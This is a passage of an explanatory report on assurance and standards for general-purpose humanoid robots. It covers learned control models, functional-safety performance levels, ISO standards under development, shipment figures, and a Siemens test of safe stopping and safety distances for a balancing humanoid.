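# Assurance and Trust Infrastructure for General-Purpose Humanoid and Mobile Robots: What Has Been Proposed and What Is Missing

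## What these robots are and what assurance has to supply

A general-purpose robot is a robot sold to do many tasks in many places, including tasks its maker did not program individually. The best known are humanoids, which have a torso, two arms and a head, on legs or a wheeled base. Definitions of a humanoid vary. *Humanoid Factors* (Liu, Sadikoglu and colleagues, 2026) counts only machines with two walking legs and dexterous hands as full humanoids, and treats wheeled and stationary machines as variants. According to The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*, the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), which compiles the industry's statistics, includes any robot with a human-like appearance that operates autonomously in a place designed for people, with or without legs.

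A humanoid robot's legs matter more for safety than its resemblance to a person. A dynamically stable robot stays upright only while its controller actively balances it, so it can fall when it loses power or control, whereas a robot on a broad wheeled base stays upright when its battery dies.

Assurance is confidence that a robot is acceptably safe for a stated use, justified by evidence that others can check. People who buy, insure or work beside these robots need it, but few can produce the evidence themselves. They depend on trust infrastructure, the shared institutions and systems that let strangers rely on a robot, such as standards, test bodies, identity registers, records, investigators and insurers.

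A humanoid working in a care home might weigh 60 kg, walk on two legs, and carry linen and meals. It would share corridors with residents who are frail and sometimes confused, and with visitors who have never encountered a robot. Its maker might sell the same model to warehouses. Research on robots for older people helps only partly here. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* describes a 2025 review of 41 studies on emotional support, communication, physical assistance and health management. The reviewers reported benefits for depression and quality of life, but also concerns about usability and safety.

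### From programmed motion to learned motion

A classic industrial robot follows the same path every time. An engineer guides the arm through a series of positions or enters them as coordinates, and the controller stores them. Later robots used vision, force and touch but still reacted through fixed if-then rules. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) dates these robots to the 1970s through the 2000s. With either design, an engineer can describe in writing what the robot will do before it runs, and an assessor can check that description.

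A vision-language-action model (VLA) replaces those instructions with a learned function, a neural network that turns camera images and instructions in words into robot movements. *CLIFT* (2026), which adapts a Google DeepMind VLA to a Chinese humanoid called the Unitree G1, gives enough detail to follow the loop:

1. Two cameras in the head supply images, while sensors in the body supply joint positions, the tilt of the torso and the height of the base.
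2. The VLA combines these with the instruction and outputs 1.6 seconds of motion. For the arms and hands it gives target joint angles, and for the legs only a walking velocity and a heading.
3. A separate controller, which learned by trial and error, converts the targets into commands for every joint and keeps the robot balanced.
4. Once the robot has carried out the 1.6 seconds of motion, the VLA plans again.

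A visitor walking at one metre per second covers 1.6 m between one plan and the next. On a robot built this way, something other than the VLA has to protect against collisions in that interval.

Many humanoids also have a planner above the VLA. The planner works out the steps of the task and the VLA turns them into low-level commands, as SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind debuts Gemini Robotics 2 model series for humanoid robots* (2026) explains. Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2 on 30 July 2026. In the company's own account, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, Parada (2026) writes that the planner handles tasks that last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions, and that the VLA now controls an entire humanoid, where its predecessors moved only the upper body for work at a table. Parada concedes that movement speed still has to improve. The American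 maker Figure takes a similar approach. Its *Introducing Helix 02* describes a network that receives camera, touch and body-position signals and outputs commands for the whole body, supported by a base layer trained entirely in simulation.

With a VLA, an assessor can no longer look for the line of code that makes the robot slow down near a wheelchair, because no such line exists. If the robot does slow down, it learned to do so in training, and the behaviour may vary with the lighting, the clutter in the room or the wording of the request. Yang and colleagues point out that a mistake at an early stage alters the inputs to later stages, so a misread scene can lead to a wrong plan and then to a wrong movement, even if the motors work perfectly.

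### The basic terms of machine safety

In machine safety, a field much older than learned robot control, a hazard is a potential source of harm, and risk combines the probability of that harm with its severity. The care-home robot's hazards include a 60 kg body that could fall on a resident, hot soup, and a moving forearm that could trap fingers against a door frame. The risk from each depends on how often people come close, whether they could get out of the way, and how bad the injury would be.

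Functional safety is the discipline of making the parts of a control system that prevent harm reliable enough, and proving that they are. These parts carry out safety functions, such as stopping the machine when a person comes within a set distance. A safety function usually brings the machine to a safe state, the condition it enters when something goes wrong, which for most machines is power off. A bench saw is harmless within seconds of losing power, but a walking robot falls over, so its safe state depends on a working controller. Certification methods that assume power off is safe therefore don't fully cover balancing robots, a shortfall called the fail-passive gap.

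ISO 13849-1, the international standard for the safety-related parts of control systems, grades the reliability of a safety function by Performance Level (PL), from a (lowest) to e (highest). Each level corresponds to a band of PFHD, the average probability of a dangerous failure per hour. The right-hand columns below apply the upper limit of each band to a robot that works 16 hours a day.

| Level | PFHD | One robot: average time between dangerous failures | 10,000 robots: dangerous failures per year |
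|---|---|---|---|
| PL d | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ | about 170 years | about 58 |
| PL e | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ | about 1,700 years | about 6 |

A dangerous failure here means that the protection is missing, and someone gets hurt only if they need it at that moment. Even so, the last column shows why a level that seems more than adequate for one machine is worth rechecking for a large fleet.

The standard also contains a risk graph for choosing the level from three judgements: how serious the injury could be, how often people are exposed, and whether they could avoid it. A robot falling onto a frail resident is serious, and residents are near the robot all day. The graph therefore leads to PL d if residents could usually step aside and PL e if they could not. The same robot could need a more reliable safety function in a care home than in a warehouse with trained, agile staff.

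Engineers calculate PFHD from component failure rates, redundancy and the system's ability to detect its own faults. It covers component failures, such as a relay that welds shut or a sensor that sticks at one value. It does not cover a VLA mistaking a resident under a blanket for an empty chair, because no component has failed.

Standards, certificates and laws are also distinct. A standard is a technical document that sets out requirements or test methods, written by a committee at a body such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Makers follow it by choice unless a law or contract makes it binding. A certificate is a named body's statement that a particular product, which may be only one component of the robot, met particular requirements. A law determines whether the maker may sell the robot and whether the care home may use it. A care home could receive a robot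 that is legal to sell and has a PL d certificate for its stop circuit, even though no dedicated standard covers its balance. ISO's standard for balancing robots is not planned until 2028.

### Robots made, shipped and at work

Manufacturers are already shipping humanoids before that standard is ready. CGTN (2026) reported that the research firm IDC counted about 18,000 shipped worldwide in 2025, six times the previous year's number. A Chinese report put China's shipments at about 14,400, or 84.7% of the total, which implies about 17,000 worldwide. TechNode (2026) reported in January that Omdia, another research firm, expected only about 13,000.

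Counts of humanoid robot shipments in the first half of 2026 differ by more than a factor of two. China Economic Net's *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (2026) gives more than 40,000 for China alone, which Global Times' *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026) traces to an industry group, the China Humanoid Robotics and Embodied Intelligence Committee of 100. China Daily's *Chinese humanoid robot makers hold 97% global shipments in H1* (2026) gives about 19,100 worldwide, from the research firm Smart Analytics Global. Both counts put China's share of the market at 97%. The lower count comes with figures for individual makers (about 8,400 from AgiBot and 5,900 from Unitree), while China Economic Net cautions that the report behind the higher count did not disclose its method.

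Expectations for the full year are just as far apart. The Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa describes the 40,000 as robots produced and gives an expected output of more than 100,000 in China for 2026. TechNode (2026) reported in August that Smart Analytics Global projected 60,000 shipments worldwide. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *What is a humanoid robot?* (2026) cites the firm's later estimate of 16,500 for the third quarter, which would bring its nine-month total to 35,600. The annual number is rising several-fold on any of these counts. Prices have also fallen, with the average Unitree humanoid costing 72% less in 2025 than in 2023, according to Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming*.

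Fewer humanoids appear to be doing productive work than have been built or sold. According to China Economic Net's summary of its listing prospectus, Unitree built 5,716 humanoids in 2025, shipped 5,511 and booked 5,215 as sales, and some customers had not yet accepted their robots at the end of the year. The IFR counted about 7,000 humanoids sold in 2025 for industrial and professional service use, excluding consumer and military robots. Its secretary general, Susanne Bieller, told Reuters that many of these were not doing productive work, because research institutions had bought them or companies were using them to generate training data. Alex Zhou, founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, estimates that of about 20,000 humanoids installed in 2025, the number working is in the low thousands, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026). This is one founder's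 estimate, but it is consistent with Bieller's remarks.

Public figures don't show how many humanoids do useful work without supervision. The best-documented workplace is a warehouse in Flowery Branch, Georgia, where the logistics company GXO has used Agility Robotics' Digit to move more than 100,000 totes since 2024. Agility lists three robots there and reports about 98% accuracy "while on-task", along with more than 65,000 operating hours across all its sites. Nexithon Technologies could find no published figure for the share of tasks that need a person. Even the number of robots deployed can be uncertain. The car-parts maker Schaeffler says three Digits work in its American plants, but Agility's slides say eight.

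The newest announcements are mostly about future deployments. GXO and Apptronik aim to put up to 1,000 Apollo humanoids in warehouses over four years if trials succeed (Robotics & Automation News, *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots*, November 2026). Tesla has moved its target for delivering Optimus to customers to late 2027. *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) attributes the delay to problems with hands, durability and AI.

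Homes are harder for robots than warehouses. In September 2026 Figure published results from its own test in 30 homes that its robots had not encountered in training, with chores such as folding towels and making beds. The robots completed the whole task in 56% of trials, compared with 9% for a model that lacked the company's dataset of human behaviour. The American firm 1X is taking orders for NEO, a 30 kg home humanoid. According to SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, early owners' robots will manage only basic chores alone, and for anything else owners can book a session in which a 1X employee steers the robot remotely through a virtual-reality headset.

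### Why a race is weak evidence of safety

In 2026 a humanoid named Lightning autonomously navigated the Beijing half-marathon and finished in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, nearly seven minutes faster than the human world record, according to The Next Web's *China is giving every humanoid robot a 29-character ID code*. The run is evidence about motors, batteries, cooling and balance at speed, but it doesn't show whether a robot can hand a tray to someone with a tremor. Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) identifies the main difficulty of robotics as doing even a simple task correctly in a new setting or with new objects, which a robot in a care home would have to do every day.

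If the run had no dangerous faults, and assuming for simplicity a constant failure rate, 50 minutes of operation shows with 95% confidence only that such faults occur less than about 3.6 times per hour. Showing by observation alone that the rate is below 10⁻⁶ per hour, the upper limit of PL d, would take about three million hours without a dangerous failure. Agility's 65,000 hours would fall short by a factor of about 46, even if they included no such failures. Assurance therefore cannot rest on operating experience alone and must also rely heavily on calculation, deliberate fault tests and separate protective systems.

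Demonstrations also leave doubt about who was controlling the robot. SlashGear's *Yes, The Neo Robot Is Real* reports that when The Wall Street Journal spent a day with NEO in October 2025, a person with a headset directed every task. Remote operation is a legitimate part of the product, and 1X has been open about it. But a film of the robot emptying a dishwasher is evidence about the hardware and the operator, and may not be evidence about the learned model.

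A robot's surroundings also affect how far its track record applies elsewhere. In BMW's pilot in South Carolina, the Figure 02 robot moved more than 90,000 components in about 1,250 hours, and BMW's account also describes additional safety barriers and partitions. A factory manager can learn something useful about throughput from those hours, but a care home can learn little from them because it cannot put a fence between the robot and the residents it serves.

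### The jobs of trust infrastructure

The care home therefore needs more than a capable robot and its maker's assurances. Someone has to do each of the following jobs and be able to show that they did it.

| Job | What it settles for the care-home robot |
|---|---|
| Set limits | How fast may it walk near a resident, and how hard may it touch one? |
| Test | Does it keep to those limits with real linen, wet floors and people who behave unexpectedly? |
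| Certify | Has a competent body independent of the maker checked the evidence? |
| Permit | May the maker sell it for this use, and may the home operate it? |
| Identify | Which machine is this, and which software is it running today? |
| Record | What did it sense, what did it do, and was a remote operator in control? |
| Investigate | Why did it fall on Tuesday, and could others of the same model fall in the same way? |
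| Compensate | Who pays the injured resident, and how soon? |

These jobs depend on one another. A test result applies to a stated use and a particular software version, so an update can undermine a certificate unless somebody can identify which version the robot is now running. Without records, an investigator has to rely on witnesses, some of whom may have dementia. An insurer that cannot obtain failure data has to guess at a premium or refuse cover. Progress on a single job, such as the identity code that China has begun to assign to its humanoids, is useful, but its value to the care home depends on whether the supporting test results, records and liability rules also exist.

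## Choosing the standards that apply

An assessor judging the care-home robot first has to find out which safety standards apply to it. That depends on what kind of machine it is, what job it does and who can come near it.

Machinery standards come in three layers. A type-A standard, such as ISO 12100 on risk assessment, sets general principles for all machines. A type-B standard, such as ISO 13849-1, the source of the Performance Levels, deals with one aspect of safety across many machines. A type-C standard covers one kind of machine in detail and takes precedence wherever it departs from the other two, so an assessor looks for one first. If no type-C standard fits, the maker has to list the hazards, estimate the risks and justify each protective measure under the general standards, and the assessor has no agreed benchmark for that kind of machine.

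Where a robot works often determines whether the standards for industrial or service robots apply. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements*, a working draft of requirements common to both types, defines an industrial environment as a workplace that excludes the public or restricts its access. Service robots may meet people of any age or ability. A robot in the corridors of a care home is a service robot because residents and visitors move around freely there, even though the home is a workplace for its staff. The same robot would be an industrial robot in a warehouse closed to the public.

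### Industrial robots and driverless trucks

ISO 10218 is the main standard for industrial robots. ISO published the current edition in February 2025, after nearly eight years of work, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025). Part 1 covers the robot as a partly completed machine, such as an arm that does not yet have a gripper or a task. Part 2, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), covers the finished application, from integration and commissioning to decommissioning.

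Applying Part 2 produces a robot cell. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* explains that a cell does not need a fence, because safety scanners, light curtains or the robot's own safety functions can protect people instead. But the standard doesn't address the risks of a robot that travels. ISO's robotics committee gave this as one reason for a new standard in the proposal *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability*.

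ISO 3691-4 does cover travel, since it applies to driverless industrial trucks such as automated pallet carriers, but according to the same proposal it excludes robots that balance actively. ISO is also drafting a standard for other industrial mobile robots, and the working draft excludes both the trucks and the balancing robots. The United States already has a national series for industrial mobile robots. Automation World's *New ANSI Standard Completes Industrial Mobile Robot Safety Series* (2026) reports that the Association for Advancing Automation (A3), the industry's trade association, completed the series in September with a part on the responsibilities of companies that use the robots.

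No published ISO standard is written for walking humanoids. A warehouse that buys one can apply parts of ISO 10218 to the robot's arms, but it has to address balance separately.

### Service robots

For robots outside industry, the standard in force in June 2026 was ISO 13482, *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014). It covers mobile servant robots, physical assistant robots (mostly wearable devices) and robots that carry people. The care-home humanoid would have to count as a mobile servant robot. The standard is about tasks that improve the quality of life of the robot's users, so bringing meals to residents fits well, but hauling dirty linen for the laundry staff fits less obviously.

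A revision under way would remove that doubt, since it covers both professional and personal service robots. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), the version that national standards bodies voted on, excludes industrial robots, driverless trucks, toys, medical devices, military robots and anything that travels faster than 20 km/h. It applies to a robot with several intended uses if any of them falls within its scope, so a maker that sells one model to warehouses and care homes could not avoid it by calling the robot industrial.

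The draft also has no requirements for transporting people. If the home began using its robot to carry a resident from bed to chair, the standard would not cover that task, even though the robot had not changed. This is a recurring problem for general-purpose robots, because a software update or a new instruction can add a task that nobody considered when choosing the standards.

ISO registered the final draft of the new edition of ISO 13482 for formal approval in July 2025, and its project page still showed the draft at that stage in June 2026. The testing company Intertek already refers to an "EN ISO 13482:2026" in a webinar advertisement, *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300*. That suggests publication this year, but a buyer should confirm with ISO that the new edition has been published before accepting a certificate that cites it.

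Intertek also lists UL 3300, which covers service and consumer robots, among the North American requirements. Certification to ISO 13482 does not certify a robot to UL 3300, so a maker selling on both continents has to check the robot against each standard.

### ISO 25785-1 and robots that balance

ISO is writing a standard for balancing robots, ISO 25785-1. It applies to robots with "actively controlled stability", ISO's term for dynamic stability. The committee draft, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, does not require a particular number of legs, wheels or arms.

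The scope does not mention humanoids. Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at A3, told a conference in Seoul in February 2026 that this is because the industry struggles to agree on what a humanoid is, as designs differ in their arms, legs and wheels (ZDNet Korea, *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화*). ISO instead grouped robots by a hazard they share. The class includes four-legged inspection robots and two-wheeled machines that balance like a scooter, but not humanoids on a broad wheeled base.

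Working Group 12 of ISO's robotics committee is writing the standard. ISO approved the project in May 2025, and by February 2026 the group had met in Boston, Barcelona and Seoul. According to Franklin, it had more than 120 expert members from 17 countries. Manufacturers and suppliers are well represented. The project leader is a safety engineer at Agility Robotics, and the components supplier Novanta also takes part. Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* describes multi-day meetings where members debate the draft wording in detail, with smaller technical groups working between sessions.

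In June 2026, ISO 25785-1 was a committee draft under consultation. It still had to pass a wider vote of national bodies and a final approval. Franklin gave a target of about May 2028, 36 months after the project was approved, and called this fast for a standard. It may be too fast, given that national bodies finished voting on the ISO 13482 revision in November 2024 and ISO had still not published it 19 months later. At that pace, the equivalent vote on ISO 25785-1 would have to close by about October 2026 to meet the target.

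DIN's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability* dates a parallel European project to January 2026. Part 1 of the standard covers the robot. The standard will also need a separate Part 2 to cover the robot's integration into an application, such as the layout of the aisles it walks through.

Several exclusions matter for humanoids even in industry:

- The draft leaves out robots whose speed and direction of travel are solely under an operator's control. A humanoid that walks only when someone steers it is outside the scope, whereas one that also walks autonomously appears to be inside it.
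- It does not cover hazards related to specific hygiene requirements, which a food factory would have to address separately.
- It does not apply to any robot in a non-industrial environment, and it refers readers to other standards, such as ISO 13482, for those.

In ZDNet Korea's *애질리티로보틱스 "휴머노이드, 집보다 공장이 먼저"*, the project leader defends starting with industry because a factory can control access and train its workers, while a home may contain a baby or a pet. He wants makers to prove safety first in restricted work cells, then in shared work, then in close interaction, and finally in homes. This order is persuasive for engineering work, but 1X and Figure are already moving into homes without waiting for standards to follow the same sequence.

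### Where the choice runs out

The assessor of the care-home robot is left with ISO 13482. ISO 10218 and ISO 3691-4 are for industrial robots and trucks. ISO 25785-1 would suit the machine, but it is for industrial settings, and the robot shares corridors with residents and visitors. The home could perhaps confine the robot to a staff-only laundry room and argue that the room is industrial, but then the robot could not deliver meals.

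The 2024 draft of ISO 13482 has clauses on instability during travel, while carrying loads and after a collision, and one on stability control. The stability control clause shares one of the draft's more than 120 pages with force control and other subjects, so it can hardly explain in detail how to show that a 60 kg robot will stay upright, or fall without hurting anyone, when its controller fails. The committee wrote the 2014 edition years before makers shipped walking humanoids in large numbers, and none of its three robot types is specific to servant robots that can fall on the people they serve.

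ISO's division of work helps explain the gap. According to its list of working groups, Working Group 2 covers service robot safety and Working Group 12 covers balancing robots, but only at industrial sites. Common requirements for industrial and service robots might eventually connect the two areas, but they were only a working draft in April 2026.

For now, an assessor would probably have to combine documents. They could use ISO 13482 for the hazards it was written for, such as batteries, hot surfaces and collisions. They could use the ISO 25785-1 draft to decide what to examine about balance, though its requirements may be too weak for a resident with a walking frame if they were written for trained adult workers. They would need to cover all other hazards in a risk assessment under ISO 12100. If the maker offers an ISO 13482 certificate, the home should ask whether and how the certifier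 examined a fall after loss of power with a person within reach.

### Lee's critique of the ISO 13482 revision

Critics of the revised standard have concerns beyond falls. In IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026), Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher at South Korea's Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, argues that the standard fails to deal with how people and robots affect each other. For example, a resident might hesitate and step aside as a robot approaches, then step back into its new path after it replans. These movements could be dangerous in combination even if each is reasonable. Lee says the revision acknowledges such hazards but provides no binding criteria, test methods or enforcement for them.

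The 2024 draft partly supports him on limits. It defines a hazardous force or speed as one that creates an unacceptable risk but gives no numbers, so someone still has to decide what is acceptable. However, it does set binding criteria for the control system, in a mandatory annex on how well safety functions must perform.

His criticism about test methods holds only in its narrow form. The draft has sections on verification and validation for most hazards, including autonomous decisions and people's awareness of the robot. ISO's *Robotics — Application of ISO 13482* also describes safety tests for personal care robots, but manufacturers choose the tests and their parameters based on their own risk assessments, and may substitute other tests. One manufacturer might test with healthy adults and another with people who use walking frames, and the second set of results would be much better evidence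 of safety in a care home.

Enforcement is a weaker objection, at least against the committee, because ISO cannot enforce any of its standards.

Lee also asks whose way of walking, and whose idea of acceptable risk, the standard treats as normal. He argues that the working groups do not systematically include older adults, who are often the intended users of care robots. A footnote in the draft illustrates his point. The drafters evidently saw that an existing standard's figures for how fast people approach a machine may not suit everyone, but they left the problem to each maker who uses those figures, who must consider whether they suit the intended users, "especially for elderly people and children".

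### Frameworks and plans

Several other projects with "standards" in their titles do not yet give an assessor anything to test against. One is *A Pathway Study For Future Humanoid Standards* (2025), from the IEEE Humanoid Study Group. IEEE is a professional body for engineers that also publishes standards, but a maker cannot claim conformity with this document because it is a study of what future standards should address, including the risks peculiar to humanoids.

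China's programme is much larger. In February 2026 a technical committee under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology presented a national standards system for humanoids and other AI-driven robots. 24chasa.bg's *КМГ*, relaying China Media Group, lists its six parts:

1. common foundations
2. brain-like and intelligent computing
3. limbs and components
4. complete machines and systems
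5. applications
6. safety and ethics

More than 120 research institutes, companies and industrial users contributed to the system. It is best understood as a framework that sorts standards by subject. The requirements have to come from the individual standards.

In August 2026 the ministry published a draft guideline calling for at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots by 2028, and for more than 200 companies to promote and apply them. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) reports that the draft covers test methods, capability grades, unique identifiers, safety governance and social impact assessments. Public comment closed on 23 September.

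The Chinese draft defines humanoids by their human-like form and ability to perform complex tasks autonomously, whereas ISO 25785-1 defines its class as robots that need active balance. A wheeled humanoid could therefore fall under only the Chinese standards, and a robot dog under only the ISO one. Makers that want to sell in both markets may find that certificates with similar names cover different machines.

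South Korea has started more recently. 김 (2026), in *휴머노이드 가이드라인 마련 착수…내년 시범보급 등 확산 대응*, reports that the Korea Institute for Robot Industry Advancement and other bodies are drafting a guideline on humanoid safety and performance, which they plan to refine through tests on real robots and comments from industry. The government intends to buy and distribute about 1,700 robots next year, so the guideline may be needed soon.

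| Document | Latest confirmed status | Use for the care-home robot |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218-1 and -2:2025 | Published requirements | Wrong setting |
| ISO 3691-4 | Published requirements | Wrong machine and setting |
| ISO 13482:2014 | Published requirements | Applies if the robot counts as a mobile servant |
| UL 3300 | Published requirements | Relevant to sale in North America |
| ISO 13482 revision | Final draft (June 2026) | Closest fit once published, with little on active balance |
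| ISO 25785-1 | Committee draft (June 2026) | Right machine, wrong setting |
| IEEE study | Study of future standards | Background only |
| China's six-part system | Framework (February 2026) | No test or limit by itself |
| China's 100 standards | Draft plan (August 2026) | Nothing to apply yet |
| South Korea's guideline | In drafting (October 2026) | Nothing to apply yet |

### Whether to standardize early

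People in the field disagree about how much to fix in standards while humanoid designs are still changing. Franklin argues for starting early because countries can adopt an ISO standard as their own, which spares makers from redesigning a robot for each market, and because companies that plan for certification from the start avoid expensive changes later. She represents a trade association, so her emphasis on market access is unsurprising, but others reach a similar conclusion out of concern for safety. In *Safety must come before profits in deploying humanoids*, Park (2026) wants authorities to set requirements for sensor accuracy, response speed and emergency stops before large-scale deployment.

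The lack of a standard can also hold back deployment. South Korean workplace rules generally require a fence around a working industrial robot unless it meets a Korean or international safety standard. Collaborative arms can qualify through ISO 10218, but an adviser at the law firm Hwawoo points out in ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 로봇이 산업현장서 사고친다면?* that humanoids have no settled standard to meet. In *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), a release carried by LiveNews.co.nz, the International Federation of Robotics also lists safety standards among the challenges limiting wider adoption.

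Lee warns that manufacturers and committees may build safety assumptions into products and standards before regulators and users can question them, and that these assumptions become much harder to change once robots are widely used.

ISO's record partly supports this concern. Franklin notes that ISO reviews its standards at least every five years, but a review can leave the text unchanged. ISO confirmed the 2014 edition of ISO 13482 in a 2020 review, and that edition was still current in June 2026, more than 12 years after publication. The 2011 edition of ISO 10218 was not replaced until 2025. If ISO 25785-1 appears in 2028 and lasts as long as either edition, a poorly chosen limit could remain in force until 2040 or later.

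Waiting would not solve the problem, however, because makers are already building their own assumptions into the robots they ship. China's ministry wants to be able to deploy humanoids at a scale of 10,000 units by the end of 2026, two years before the target date for its key standards. Research has not yet settled what the requirements should be, either. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most concentrated on physical safety, with less attention to standards and to social and ethical questions.

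Early standards are easiest to justify for definitions, test methods and the reporting of results, which let people compare designs without choosing between them. They are harder to justify for numerical limits that lack injury data and for rules that assume one design. ISO first issued its guidance on collaborative robots as a separate technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, then brought it into ISO 10218 in the 2025 revision. A similar specification for balancing robots in public places would give the care home something to test against before a full standard is ready.

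## Showing that a walking robot can stop safely

Until ISO finishes its standard for balancing robots, an assessor has to decide what evidence would show that such a robot can stop safely. Most other protective measures depend on a safe stop. For example, detecting a resident in the robot's path does little to protect them if the robot falls on them while stopping.

### Why cutting the power fails

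EN 60204-1, the European standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop:

- Category 0 cuts power to the motors immediately.
- Category 1 keeps the power on while the machine slows down under control, then cuts it.
- Category 2 also slows the machine under control, but leaves the power on afterwards.

The standard allows only categories 0 and 1 for an emergency stop. Both end with the machine's power off, which makes a standing biped collapse. Even with its joints locked by brakes, the robot would become a standing pendulum and topple, according to RPTU's *AI-SafeHumanRobot*, which describes a German university project on the problem.

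Ding, Cui and colleagues, engineers at Siemens, named the fail-passive gap in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026), the most detailed study of it so far.

The stop category for a robot that halts but keeps balancing on its feet is unsettled. Ding and colleagues tentatively compare their robot's halt to category 1, but they have not verified whether or when the robot removes power. If it never does, the halt is closer to category 2 and would not qualify as an emergency stop under EN 60204-1.

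### The Siemens test cell

Ding and colleagues surrounded a Unitree G1 humanoid with conventional safety equipment to find out how far the established methods would reach. The robot carries a one-inch cube between two workstations in a cell measuring 3 m by 1.5 m. A conveyor closes off most of the perimeter, and a light curtain, a row of beams that detects anyone passing through, guards the open side. The safety function works in three stages:

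1. Detection: the light curtain or an emergency stop button sends a signal to a fail-safe input module.
2. Evaluation: a fail-safe programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that checks itself for faults, decides that the robot must stop.
3. Reaction: the PLC sends a wireless message, and software on the robot's own computer tells the walking controller to come to a balanced standstill.

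The message uses PROFIsafe, a protocol with sequence numbers and checksums that expose lost or corrupted messages. If valid messages stop arriving, a watchdog timer runs out and the robot halts anyway. It may not move again until an operator resets the system.

Ding and colleagues illustrate a fully rated chain with PFHD values from a Siemens example for ordinary machinery. The reaction in that example consists of two contactors, which are heavy-duty switches that cut the power.

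| Stage | PFHD in the Siemens example | Equivalent in the G1 cell |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.91 × 10⁻⁹ | Light curtain and emergency stop: calculable |
| Evaluation | 5.00 × 10⁻⁹ | Fail-safe PLC: calculable |
| Reaction | 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ | Wireless link, onboard software and balance controller: no value |
| Whole chain | 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ | No value |

The example's dangerous failure rate is far below the upper limit for PL e. At this rate, ten thousand machines working 16 hours a day would together have about one dangerous failure every two years. But the rate is for the example's components, and Siemens has not yet done the calculation for the devices in the G1 cell.

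Contactors are easy to rate because engineers know how many switching cycles they last, a second contactor can cut the power if the first one sticks, and the PLC checks that both have opened. Nobody has comparable failure data for the G1's balance controller, which is proprietary and runs on an ordinary commercial computer. The chain's probability of dangerous failure per hour (PFHD) is the sum of the values for its stages, so the whole stop can't be rated without a value for the controller.

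A safety-rated computer on the robot would supply only part of the missing value. The probability of dangerous failure per hour (PFHD) would still not account for the robot slipping on a wet floor while every component works.

The robot also has a lidar (laser scanner) that makes it stop for obstacles. Ding and colleagues left the lidar out of their safety argument because they had not shown that it was reliable or independent of the rest of the system. A care-home corridor has no light curtain, so a robot there would have to depend on onboard sensing like this.

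### What twelve trials can show

Ding and colleagues interrupted communication while the robot was moving, using four methods with three trials each. They switched off the wireless access point, disconnected an antenna, unplugged the wired connection and stopped the PLC. In all twelve trials, the robot reached a balanced standstill in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds.

This is good evidence that the watchdog works, but weak evidence about how often a stop ends in a fall. Twelve successes out of twelve are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate as high as 22% per stop. Showing that no more than one stop in 1,000 fails would take about 3,000 consecutive successes. Even that rate might be too high for a care home, since a robot that made 20 protective stops a day would fall about every 50 days.

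The test plan also includes people breaking the light curtain while the robot is walking, picking up the cube or putting it down; emergency stops during walking and manipulation; and repeated restarts. It calls for 20 to 30 trials of each scenario, with a minimum of ten. Only the communication-loss results are available so far. Ding and colleagues left the rate of unnecessary stops, the cell's availability and how stopping distance varies with walking speed for a follow-up study.

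### How far away people have to be

The longer a robot takes to stop, the farther away a light curtain has to detect a person. ISO 13855, the standard for positioning protective equipment, gives the minimum distance as S = K × T + C. K is the person's approach speed, which the standard sets at 1,600 mm/s for walking. T is the total time from detection to standstill. C allows for how far someone can reach through the curtain before it detects them.

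The table below adds up the longest times that Ding and colleagues list for each stage. Its two columns differ only in the delay allowed for the wireless message.

| Stage | Measured wireless delay | Watchdog limit |
|---|---|---|
| Light curtain | 11 ms | 11 ms |
| Input module | 10 ms | 10 ms |
| PLC cycle | 40 ms | 40 ms |
| Wireless message | 39 ms | 192 ms |
| Reception on the robot | 20 ms | 20 ms |
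| Mechanical stop | 1,000 ms | 1,000 ms |
| Total | 1.12 s | 1.27 s |

Ding and colleagues give a worst case of about 1.1 s, which makes K × T equal to 1.76 m. That matches the measured delay, but the watchdog allows a message to arrive much later before it forces a stop. Using the watchdog limit instead raises K × T to 2.04 m. The slowest of the twelve trials took 1.3 s, longer than the T used in either calculation, even though losing communication does not involve the light curtain. The one second allowed for the mechanical stop may therefore be too short.

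C and the robot's own movement add to the distance. For a light curtain that detects objects 30 mm wide, C is 8 × (30 − 14), or 128 mm. A robot walking towards the curtain at 0.5 m/s could cover up to 0.64 m in 1.27 s. The total is about 2.8 m, and the longer side of the cell is 3 m. The curtain would have to stand well outside the cell, or the robot would have to stay away from the open side. Ding and colleagues restrict the robot's route and speed to limit its approach.

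None of these figures allows for a fall. Synapticon, a supplier of robot drives, has proposed adding a term to the distance formula to account for the area a falling humanoid could cover. For a robot 1.6 m tall, that could add roughly 1.6 m.

The care home doesn't have room for such distances. A robot that had to stay 2 m from everyone could not pass a visitor in a corridor 2 m wide. To work there, a robot would have to move more slowly and stop faster, and its maker would have to show that any harm from contact or a fall would be acceptably small.

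### Stopping in the middle of a step

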